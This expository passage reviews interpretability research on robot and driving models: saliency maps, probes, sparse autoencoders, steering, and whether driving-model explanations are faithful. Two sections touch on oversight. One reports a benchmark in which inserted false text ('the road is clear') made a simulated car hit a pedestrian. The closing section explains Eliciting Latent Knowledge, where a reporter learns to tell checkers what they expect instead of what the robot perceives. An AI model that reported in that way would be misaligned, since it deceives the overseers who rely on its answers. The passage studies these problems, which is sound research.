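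Later researchers have disputed how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the results depend partly on the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues chose, so an unchanged map does not by itself show that a method is faulty. For example, if a picture contains one prominent object, maps for very different networks may all highlight it. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a map of random noise would also pass, because it changes every time. The test is therefore most useful as a warning, and a method that passes still needs other checks.

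Maps made by deletion almost automatically pass the weight-randomization test. A detector with random weights would not reproduce the original detection, so every match would be close to zero and the map would be nearly blank. The test would be more informative for Saliency-LiDAR, whose maps might highlight a car's edges simply because most of the points are there. If the L-shape for SECOND disappeared when its weights were randomized, that would be good evidence that the shape came from what SECOND had learned.

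### Whether people can read the maps

Even an accurate map of which readings mattered helps only if somebody can interpret it. An engineer can recognize a licence plate in a point cloud, but few people could say what a highlighted patch of a radar echo represents. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to make attributions readable by attaching them to objects. Their simulated robot used a lidar to drive around obstacles, and a program reduced the lidar's 360 beams to 15 distances. For each distance, they calculated how much a slight change would affect the robot's speed. They then outlined the objects in white in virtual reality, with thicker outlines for objects that mattered more.

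Twenty-four people, most with little experience of robots, watched the robot drive for three seconds and then ranked five objects by their importance to it. Their agreement with the calculated order, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without. If no objects tied, participants put an average of 7.6 of the 10 possible pairs in the right order with the outlines and 7.1 without. The improvement was statistically significant but small, given that the thickness of the outlines showed the answer directly. Some of the differences in thickness may have been too slight to see.

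The researchers derived the correct order from the same attributions as the map, so the study tested whether people could read the map but not whether it was right. Participants who ranked nearby objects first might have been right about the robot and still lost marks. Showing the lidar beams without outlines did not significantly improve the rankings, yet participants rated their understanding of the robot at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 when they saw neither beams nor outlines. As with the nurses in the care centre, how well participants felt they understood was a poor guide to how well they did.

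The display also simplified the attributions in ways that could mislead. de Heuvel and colleagues rescaled the scores at every moment to make the highest 1, so an object could have a thick outline even when none of the objects had much effect on the robot. They also removed the scores' signs, so people couldn't tell whether more space in some direction would make the robot speed up or slow down. A number beside each outline, such as the change in speed if the object were 10 cm closer, would be less elegant but easier to check.

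### What the highlighted points meant to the machine

The rubbish container at the start of this section is one of the false detections that Schinagl and colleagues examined. PointPillars had labelled it a car, and the map highlighted its upper rear edge. The researchers concluded that the detector had mistaken the edge for a roof rail. In another case, the detector labelled a trailer a car, and the map highlighted its licence plate.

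The maps show which points produced these errors, which helps in correcting them. But "roof rail" is the researchers' interpretation. The detector may have responded to a straight edge at a certain height, to the density of points along it, or to a pattern people have no word for, and the map would be the same in each case. Changing one property at a time, for instance by lowering the edge or covering the trailer's plate with matt tape, would narrow the possibilities.

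Attribution can show which sensor readings a decision depends on without showing what the network took the object to be. Two networks could rely on the same points of a pedestrian's head and shoulders, yet one might represent a person and the other only a narrow upright shape. The difference would matter if the pedestrian bent down to tie a shoe. To look for this difference directly, researchers have to examine the representation inside the network, for example with probes, which are small models trained to recover a known fact from that representation.

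## Reading a robot's internal representations

To build a probe, a researcher records the numbers in one layer of a network and pairs each recording with a fact that somebody has measured separately. Suppose the fact is whether a robot's gripper is touching an object. If h is the list of numbers in the layer at one moment, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum s into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for recordings with contact and low for the rest. The robot's network stays fixed throughout. To predict a quantity such as the distance to an object, the probe leaves out σ and uses w · h + b directly.

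In an invented example, a layer's two values are (0.9, 0.4) when the gripper touches a cup and (0.3, 0.7) when it doesn't. A probe with weights w = (4, −2) and bias b = −1 computes sums of 1.8 and −1.2, which correspond to contact probabilities of 86% and 23%, so the layer encodes contact.

Suppose the next layer sets grip strength by adding the first number to twice the second. This gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 with contact and 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7 without. The robot grips equally hard in both cases, although the probe easily distinguishes them. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it can hold much information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

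### Checking a probe

A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in language networks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels mean nothing, success on this control task shows how much the probe can memorize. For the gripper, a researcher could label each object by a coin toss. If the probe detects contact in 95% of new recordings but also predicts the coin tosses in 90%, it may mostly be recognizing familiar objects.

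Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, built a related check into their study of networks that plan a car's path. Their probes predicted the car's speed, its acceleration and its command to go left, right or straight on, and the researchers tested them on entire drives that they had kept out of training. Another probe tried to name the drive that each moment came from. The overall score was

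0.5 · F + 0.5 · R² − 0.2 · (accuracy in naming the drive, above chance)

where F measures success on the command and R² is the share of the variation in speed and acceleration that the probe explains. The last term penalizes representations that identify the drive instead of describing the driving. The penalty is mild, since even perfect identification costs less than 0.2 points.

Comparing a probe's results with the raw sensor readings is also useful. *ML-based tactile sensor calibration* (2016) found that a linear model could estimate force from the data of two touch sensors, but estimating the curvature of the touched surface required nonlinear models. If a linear probe recovers force from a touch network, the network may only have passed on information that was already easy to read from the sensor. Recovering curvature with a linear probe would be better evidence that the network had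 computed something from the readings.

None of these checks shows whether the robot uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the robot acts differently. In the invented example, adding or subtracting any multiple of (4, −2) changes the probe's answer but leaves the grip at 1.7. The researchers who subtracted race from the representations of chest X-rays used the same idea. The change may produce a state that no sensor reading would cause, much as randomly deleting lidar points produces unnatural scans, so researchers also need to compare it with a random change of the same size.

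### Finding features without a list

A probe can find only facts that somebody thought to measure. *Position* (2025) recommends using a sparse autoencoder to discover others. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a layer is hard to read without one because the robot's network represents more quantities than the layer has numbers. Each number therefore mixes several quantities, and a single quantity, such as what the gripper is doing, is spread over several numbers.

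A sparse autoencoder rewrites the layer as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from it:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

decoder: ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each entry in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction in the layer. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|z_j|

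The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a layer contains two numbers, h = (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h perfectly from the first two features, at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, at a strength of 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first two features and 0.20 for the third, so training favours the third. The penalty also makes the strength slightly too low, because 1.95 gives a smaller total loss than 2. Many researchers avoid this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest entries of z. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which looks for patterns that accompany a robot's successes and failures, keeps the top 64 of 2,048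 features.

Features come without names. Researchers usually collect the moments at which a feature is strongest and look for something they have in common. The name is then a hypothesis. According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an explanation should be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments, and precise enough to let researchers change the model's behaviour. One such test is steering, which strengthens or weakens a feature while the network runs:

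h′ = h + (α − 1) · z_j · d_j

Here d_j is the direction of feature j. An α of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. The formula keeps the part of h that the autoencoder didn't reconstruct. It can't switch on an inactive feature, because z_j is then zero.

Testing thousands of features one by one takes a long time, so Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated each feature's effect by multiplying the output's gradient by the difference between the feature's current and average values. They then tested the most promising features directly by setting each to its average and rerunning the rest of the network. They report that suppressing features linked to errors improved scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, without retraining.

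### Steering a robot with words

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build one from a network that already handles images and text, so its layers may still contain directions that represent words like "slow", even though it now produces only movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these directions affect what a robot does.

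They did not use sparse autoencoders, which need a lot of training data. One step in each layer calculates

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m

where the lists v are fixed after training and the strengths a depend on the input. The researchers calculated which words each list favoured, grouped the lists that favoured words such as "fast" or "slow", and held their strengths at a chosen value while the robot worked.

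Researchers steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in simulation. The robot's hand moved 27.73% farther on average over ten long tasks with the "fast" group than with the "slow" one. The reported effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison apparently went slightly the other way.

The researchers then steered π0-FAST, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a real UR5 arm. They had trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket at various heights and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at various speeds. The instructions did not mention height or speed. In ten runs per condition, strengthening the "low" group produced the lowest paths, and strengthening the "slow" group produced the slowest movements. Strengthening the "high" group, the "fast" group or random groups made little difference.

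In the speed test, the arm followed the unsteered model while the researchers recorded what each steered version would have done from the same images. Using the same images made the comparison fair, but because the arm never carried out the steered movements, the test doesn't show that a steered robot would have completed the task slowly.

The experiments are good evidence that the models use directions related to speed and height. These directions concern how the robot moves rather than what it has detected. A more direct test of perception would be to strengthen a direction for "obstacle" and see whether the arm avoids an empty spot on the table.

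### An instruction that is encoded but not always used

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured both what robot models encode and what they use. The study, released in March 2026 and since revised, covers five vision-language-action models with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, as well as ACT, an 80-million-parameter model that takes no instructions. The robots made more than 420,000 attempts at tasks, almost all in simulation.

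In all five models that take instructions, a linear probe on the late layers identified the instruction's category with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then kept the scene the same and gave the robot an empty instruction. The scene mostly reveals what to do in the "object" tasks, but the same scene allows several goals in the "goal" tasks.

| Model | Object tasks: success with the instruction | Object tasks: success without it | Goal tasks: success with the instruction | Goal tasks: success without it |
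|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction for the object tasks but depended on it for the goal tasks. Nobody could have predicted this from the probe. The study also changed the instruction while keeping the scene the same, which distinguishes the information the model encodes from the information it uses.

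A robot might fail when given an empty instruction merely because it has never received one. A wrong instruction avoids this problem. When the instruction named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of attempts at object tasks, but it never did so at goal tasks. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

Grant and colleagues overstate their finding when they call behaviour "largely invariant to the prompt". Without the instruction, π0.5 lost about two thirds of its successes even in the object tasks, and SmolVLA lost all of its successes. The probe's 99% result is also less impressive than it looks, because an empty instruction differs from a full sentence in obvious ways, such as length, and a probe can tell the two apart without recovering what the sentence means. A harder test would use sentences of the same length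 and form, and require the probe to identify which object each one names.

Another experiment on the goal tasks came closer to testing the meaning. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, then added one direction, calculated from the true instruction, to a single early layer of π0.5. Successes rose from 12 to 113 out of 150. Adding a random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and adding one from a different task gave 2. Similar edits worked in four of the five models. In π0.5, they worked at layers 2 and 5 of the part that processes images and text, but a pilot had found no effect at layers 9 and 13. The model may have finished processing the instruction before those later layers. If so, they can still encode the instruction, but changing it there no longer affects the robot's actions.

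Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's internal numbers while it did task A, then gave it a scene and instruction for task B and overwrote two of its layers with the recorded numbers at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 attempts, its movements matched task A better than task B. The effect was weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). On a real UR10e arm, π0.5 did the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the roles reversed. Without copying, it did so in none of 49 attempts. When the researchers moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

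The experiment replaced the numbers in the last two of the 18 layers that generate the model's movements with copied ones, so little from the current camera image could still reach the output. Without the copied numbers, the same arm went to the object's new position. These facts weaken the conclusion that the model has stored a movement tied to fixed positions. The experiment shows that the late layers encode a movement towards a place, not a general concept such as "pick up the toy". It does not show that an unaltered robot ignores what its camera records.

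### Features that change at events

A feature in a robot's network is easier to interpret if it changes whenever the robot does something recognizable. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (first released May 2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues developed a way to find such features automatically.

Their program reduces the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, reproduce it within a set error. This gives about four to seven points per attempt, often where the hand reaches, grasps or releases something. The program then groups points with similar camera images, hand positions, gripper states and times, and keeps as events the groups that occur in at least half of the attempts at a task. It chooses these events without using the features, then scores each feature by how closely its strength around the events follows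 a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.

To test whether the selected features matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and had the robot try again. They compared these features with ones that were strong near the events, ones that were strong throughout the task, and random ones. The table shows success rates for three of the nine layers they tested this way.

| Layer | Nothing removed | Changes at events | Strong near events | Strong throughout | Random |
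|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image and text part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, movement part, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

Choosing features by events clearly helped for OpenVLA. In the movement part of π0.5, removing almost any strong feature stopped the robot from working, so choosing by events added nothing. In the part that processes images and text, removing any single feature had little effect, although the robot cannot find an object without that part. Its information is probably spread over many features, and removing them one at a time misses this, as it did with some of the cells in Thompson's circuit.

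The selected features may not be specific to their events either. Jin and colleagues found that removing a feature did nearly the same damage to the tasks for which they had chosen it as to other tasks. A feature that changes during a grasp might therefore support arm movements in general.

The autoencoder's features can leave out information the robot needs. *RAVEL* (2024) warns that the larger the reconstruction error, the less faithfully the features describe the network, and in OpenVLA even a tiny error mattered. At layer 16, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the layer's numbers, but when the researchers replaced the numbers with this reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 steps, and a small error can shift the choice and then grow as the robot continues.

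Steering produced subtler changes. Multiplying one feature of π0.5 by 1.5 made the simulated robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and multiplying another by the same amount in a different task added 7.2 cm. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. The researchers had picked the first feature at random, so the result gives little support for choosing features by events. When a real arm was told to approach red or yellow chips, weakening selected features in layer 17 left the hand farther from the correct chips. This shows that the features influenced the approach, but not that any of them represented a colour.

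### Naming what people cannot see

Suppose a feature tracks the force on a robot's wrist. The video clips in which it is strongest all show the robot pulling open a drawer, so a researcher names it "drawer", and new clips of drawers seem to confirm the name. The feature would also be strong when the robot pushed hard against a table, which would reveal the mistake, but a hard push and a light touch can look the same on video. The researcher could misname a feature that tracks a radar echo or a joint's angle in the same way, or fail to name it at all if its strongest examples seem to have nothing in common.

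The methods described so far don't solve this. Häon and colleagues relied on the model's vocabulary, which favours directions that already have a word. They also found that a direction's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Grant and colleagues named features by comparing attempts with and without a concept, such as a particular object. They scored each feature by multiplying the standardized difference in its strength by how often it was active, and found features for 79 concepts. But they acknowledge that in the standard tasks each object always appears in its usual place. A feature named "soup" may therefore represent the soup's location, and researchers would have to move the soup to find out.

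With event labels, a researcher can see when a feature changes without guessing from a few striking pictures. But Jin and colleagues find events from the hand's path alone, so their method misses an object that slips while the hand keeps moving as before. They had a vision-language model describe the events from images, which adds no information about forces. They also say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

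Independent physical measurements are a better remedy because a force sensor works even when there is nothing to see. *Heterogeneous Tactile Transformer* (2026) shows how to label slip this way. A force sensor records the forces on a touch pad while the pad's own data go to the network. A program calculates the ratio of sideways to pressing force, detects abrupt changes in it, and labels each frame as still, about to slip or slipping. If a feature follows these labels in new recordings, researchers can justifiably call it "slip" even if a video shows nothing.

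Motzkus and Bernhard similarly compared every feature with the car's measured speed and acceleration, and took the highest correlation for each. This is a sensible check, but picking the best of many features can produce a high correlation by chance. With 2,048 unrelated features and 100 independent moments, the highest would typically be about 0.34. Consecutive video frames resemble one another, so even a long recording may contain few independent moments. Researchers can guard against chance correlations by testing the chosen feature on new recordings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses another safeguard called knockoffs, which are artificial copies that share the statistical patterns of the real features but have no link to the outcome. A real feature counts only if it clearly outperforms the copies.

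Measurements that rise and fall together are hard to separate. When a gripper closes on a cup, the force, the motor current and the area of contact all increase. A feature that follows one of them will follow the others until somebody varies them separately, for instance by having the robot squeeze a hard ball and a soft one with the same force. "Correlates 0.9 with wrist force" is a clumsy name for a feature, but it doesn't go beyond the evidence. Researchers also can't use measurements to name a feature that follows something nobody has measured, and some features may need new words.

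### Touch, lidar and radar

All the robot arms in these studies relied on cameras, and people can look at the same pictures. Most of the available evidence on senses that differ more from ours concerns touch.

Many touch sensors have a camera behind a soft pad that films the pad deforming. In *The Potential of Haptic Foundation Models*, Wang, El Saddik and Dong (2026) compared ten pretrained networks for such sensors. They froze each network and trained linear probes to recover the force of contact, whether the object was slipping, and its relative motion. They note that this measures how easily a probe can recover the information, not how well the network would perform after further training. The slip probe received single frames, although slipping is a movement, so it may have responded to how far the pad had stretched sideways. Such stretching often accompanies slipping but also occurs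 when a firmly held object pulls on the pad.

*FTP-1* (2026) reports results for three sets of frozen touch features. A linear probe estimated each component of the force with an average error of 0.106 to 0.116 newtons, roughly the weight of 11 or 12 grams. On a second dataset, the error was 0.273 to 0.424 newtons. For slip, the probes scored between 0.725 and 0.786 on F1, a measure that counts both missed slips and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. These features clearly encode a good deal about contact. However, the slip probe was itself a small network, like the more flexible probes that *Sparsh* (2024) used for force and slip. Such probes need a control task more than linear probes do, because they can learn more by themselves.

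None of these probe results shows that a robot would grip better. *FORTH* (2026) observes that a summary of touch data can predict contact without containing a force signal that a robot could use. Researchers often judge a slip detector by its detection rate, delay and false alarms, but a robot can detect every slip in time and still squeeze too hard.

The closest study for lidar is *Depth-Dependent Hidden-State Collapse in Dynamical System Autoencoders for LiDAR Point-Cloud Classification* (2026). Its networks apply the same learned step several times, and a separate classifier then sorts points using the resulting representation, much as a probe would. Classification worked well with one to four repetitions, but with five the representation became nearly the same for every input, as if all the points were metamers. The study shows that a network can lose information its sensor registered,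 but it doesn't identify individual features or test what a robot would do with them.

We know of no study that uses sparse autoencoders to find and name features in a robot's lidar or radar network, and of no probing study for radar. Both methods could in principle be applied, since these networks also turn readings into lists of numbers. To test whether a car's lidar network encodes a chain across a driveway, researchers could scan many driveways with the chain up and with it down, leaving the posts in place, and train a probe to distinguish the two cases from the network's representations. They would then test the probe on new driveways. If it succeeded, they could remove the probe's direction from the representation and check whether the car still braked.

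### Unstable features and memorized tasks

Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a layer's activations equally well from different features. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on a language model from different random starting points. In one large example, only about 30% of the features matched. Häon and colleagues add that the results depend on the training data, and that robot datasets are small. Jin and colleagues report that when they retrained their autoencoders, reconstruction quality and the robot's success with the reconstructed activations stayed stable, but this doesn't show that the autoencoders learned the same features again. If a feature has a striking effect, researchers should check whether a second autoencoder contains a similar one.

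Another objection is that a robot may have memorized its tasks. Grant and colleagues describe a model that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket, but drops the can off the table when they move the basket 5 cm to the left. In an earlier benchmark they cite, small changes in object positions reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from high levels to zero, and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. If the basket is always in the same place for a given task, a probe that seems to recover the basket's position may only be detecting which task it is. Researchers can avoid this by varying the positions in the probe's training and test data.

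Most of the results also come from simulation. Grant and colleagues tested one model on a physical arm, with one pair of tasks for the copied numbers, and Häon and colleagues used two tasks. A simulator can provide exact distances and forces at every moment, which makes it excellent for training probes, but simulated contact is simpler than real contact. Tests on real robots are slow and can be dangerous. Jin and colleagues limited how far they changed features on their real arm because strong edits could cause large movements that endanger the robot and people nearby.

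## Having the machine describe or picture what it perceives

Researchers who find a feature inside a robot's network still have to work out what it stands for. Several kinds of system now make this easier by describing or drawing what the robot has detected. Their output is easy to read, but it comes from a network that learned to produce whatever its training rewarded, so it may not match what the robot has encoded or used.

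### Turning sensor readings into sentences

A language model handles text as lists of numbers, one for each word or part of a word. To connect it to a lidar, engineers add an encoder, a network that converts a scan into lists of the same length, and place these lists in front of a question such as "What is ahead?" They then train the system on scans paired with descriptions. If E(x) is the encoded scan and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the description, training minimizes

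−Σ log p(w_t | E(x), question, w₁ … w_{t−1})

The sum is small when the system gives a high probability to each word of the paired description, given the words before it. Engineers often leave the language model unchanged and train only the parts that connect it to the sensor. Touch and motion sensors need different encoders, but the procedure is the same.

The hard part is finding the descriptions, because the web has many captioned photographs but few captioned point clouds. *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (Mehta, Sharma and Thiyagarajan, 2025) lists the shortage of 3D data among the main obstacles.

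LiDAR-LLM (Yang, Liu and colleagues), published in 2025, got around the shortage by using the car's cameras. An existing model captioned the camera images taken with each scan, and GPT-4 removed statements that lidar data could not support, such as the colour of a car. In tests that required it to link words to places in a scan, the system named the right category 63.1% of the time. Its location estimates were much worse, overlapping the true ones by only 14.3% on average, so when it describes a cyclist on the left, it is more likely to be wrong about the position than about the cyclist.

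The captions also limit what the system learns to mention, as camera-supplied labels did for the network that reconstructed bodies from radio waves. GPT-4 could delete details that only the camera had recorded, but it couldn't add lidar detections that were missing from the captions. If the captioning model missed a chain across a driveway, the system learned to leave it out, even when the lidar had returned several points from it.

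Descriptions of touch have a similar weakness. For *A Touch, Vision, and Language Dataset for Multimodal Alignment* (2024), Fu, Datta and colleagues collected 44,000 pairs of touch readings and images. People described 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4V described the rest from the images, guessing how each surface felt from how it looked. A model trained on these pairs scored 12% higher than GPT-4V on a test of touch and vision, so a system can outperform the source of most of its labels. But if a surface doesn't feel the way it looks, such as foam that looks like brick, a model trained on such labels will learn the wrong word for it.

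Engineers can avoid this by computing the descriptions from the readings themselves. SensorLM (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) did this with nearly 60 million hours of smartwatch data from more than 103,000 people. Software wrote captions that gave averages and trends and included logged events such as exercise and sleep. The system then recognized activities better than earlier systems did, without extra training for that task. A robot's software could similarly caption a touch recording "force rose from 2 to 5 newtons", which anyone could check against the recording.

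### Turning internal states into pictures

A decoder is a network that produces an image from a robot's internal state. Researchers record the state and the camera image from the same moment, then train the decoder to reconstruct the image from the state alone. The robots in *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), which plan by predicting their own future states, learned with such a decoder.

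The decoder has to fill in every pixel, including those about which the state contains no information. Suppose a car's state encodes two posts beside a driveway but nothing about a chain, and 80% of such driveways in the training data had one. Let v be the darkness of the line that the decoder draws between the posts, from 0 for no chain to 1 for a clear one. Its average squared error is

0.8(1 − v)² + 0.2v²

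which is smallest at v = 0.8. The decoder will therefore draw a fairly dark chain at every driveway with posts, whether or not there is one.

Engineers can train a decoder to produce realistic pictures instead. A realistic picture either shows a chain or doesn't, so when a chain is 80% likely, this decoder might draw a sharp one in 80% of cases and none in the rest. If its choice is unrelated to whether the driveway actually has a chain, it will be wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and the picture won't show any uncertainty.

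PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) turns a heavily pixelated portrait into a sharp one by searching for a realistic face that would look the same when pixelated. When people gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. That face matched the pixels, but the system's model of faces supplied the details they lacked.

Researchers can test whether a chain in the decoder's picture came from the robot's internal state by recording the same driveway with the chain up and with it down. If the decoder draws a chain both times, the chain didn't come from the state. If the decoder leaves the chain out, the state may still contain it, because such a thin line covers so few pixels that omitting it barely raises the decoder's error.

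### Reasons that accompany a driving decision

Some driving models generate a sentence of explanation along with each planned path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that uses two front cameras and the car's recent motion. The model first generates a text such as "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", where "ego" means the car, and then a path for about the next six seconds.

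Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. In difficult scenes, a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained to generate explanations planned paths with 12% less error than one trained only on paths. This suggests that the explanations are functional, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

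The design allows the path to follow the text but doesn't force it to. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that plans the path can access the stored states for the images, the car's motion and the text together at every layer, so it can rely on the images and ignore the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that in some other models, the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

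The training data give another reason to doubt Alpamayo-R1's explanations. Models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the example explanations from recordings of past drives, and people verified roughly a tenth. Each example gives a reason inferred from the camera footage with knowledge of what the car did next. Alpamayo-R1 therefore learned to give the reason an informed onlooker would give.

NVIDIA then trained a small version further with different rewards. A second model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. A simple program checked whether the path contained the manoeuvre that the text described.

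| Reward | Quality of explanation | Consistency with path (0 to 1) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding quality alone produced explanations that a grader preferred but that matched the car's behaviour less often. The second reward corrected this, but agreement between text and path doesn't show that the text influenced the path, because both could have come from the images.

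### Changing the text and watching the path

Researchers can test whether the text influences the path by replacing the text and keeping everything else the same. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with several models in a driving simulator. In one model, ORION, the text and the path usually agreed. At speeds of 2 to 4 m/s, 96.5% of texts that called for acceleration came with a matching plan.

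The researchers then inserted a text that ORION had generated while braking. This shortened the distance the car planned to cover in 3 seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 m. The meaning of the text apparently didn't affect the planned path.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version with more training for consistency, responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in the next 2 seconds by 0.35 m, while text about speeding up lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers kept inserting text about a car ahead, the simulated car had fallen 20 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the editing itself didn't cause these changes.

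In another test, the researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting the false statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. Text that influences the car's path explains its driving better than text that doesn't, but it also means that a mistaken sentence can cause a crash.

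Alpamayo had learned from real roads, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made it depend more on the text than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real drives instead. They altered the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text and subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing it. The path changed 14 to 19% as much as it did when they blanked out the camera images. Blank images are an extreme comparison, but the result suggests that the text affects the path, though far less than the images do.

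When Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. For AutoVLA, a model from another group, the path matched the text in 187 of 202 scenes. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose texts often describe a small nudge around an obstacle. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right can finish to the right of where it was heading. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended 7 m apart at the median, which suggests that many were full turns. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions that could determine both its text and its path.

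Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in the text from the camera images and ran the models again. The new texts no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the models' mentions of objects depend on what the cameras record. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text, so an explanation can correctly describe what is on the road and still be wrong about what the car is doing.

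A text can also be a useful warning even if it isn't a faithful explanation. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added noise, fog or lighting changes to images from 1,996 drives. When Alpamayo-R1's text changed by even one word, its path moved by roughly 2.7 m per point, compared with 0.5 m when the text stayed the same. The researchers did not edit the text, so the altered images may have changed the text and the path separately. A monitor could still use a change in the text as a sign of trouble. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a related check: whether text and path agree while the car is driving.

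Asking a model questions about the scene cannot replace these tests. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked driving models which objects affected the car and what would change without them. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths.

### A person behind smoke

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why even a system built only to report what a robot has detected may learn to do something else. It considers a "reporter", a network that receives another network's internal state and answers questions about it. People train the reporter by rewarding answers they have checked and found correct.

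Suppose a robot has a camera and a radar, and its internal state encodes people whom either sensor detects. The reporter has to answer "Is there a person ahead?", and the people who check its answers watch the camera's video. Training could produce a direct translator, which answers according to the robot's state, or a human simulator, which works out what the checkers would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

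| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, person | Yes | Yes |
| Clear air, nobody | No | No |
| Smoke, person detected by radar | Yes | No |
| Smoke, nobody | No | No |

If the training data contain 10,000 scenes in clear air, the direct translator, which reports what the machine perceives, gets the same score as a reporter that predicts what human checkers would say. Adding smoky scenes can give the direct translator the lower score. If 50 of them hide a person and the checkers, seeing only smoke, mark "no" as correct, it loses 50 points for correctly answering "yes". Camera captions could likewise penalise the lidar system trained on them for reporting people the camera couldn't see.

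The authors consider a series of remedies and look for a case in which each would fail. One is to equip the checkers better, for example with radar plots and AI assistants. The checkers then make fewer mistakes, but the reporter can learn to predict their conclusions, including any that are still wrong.

Another remedy is to favour simple reporters, but this may fail if the robot represents the world so differently from us that translating its internal state is more complicated than predicting human judgement. The remedy relies on translation being simpler because it only has to read off what is already there, while prediction requires a model of a human. Favouring reporters that need little computation has a similar problem, since translating an enormous internal state could take longer than imitating a person who considers only a few facts.

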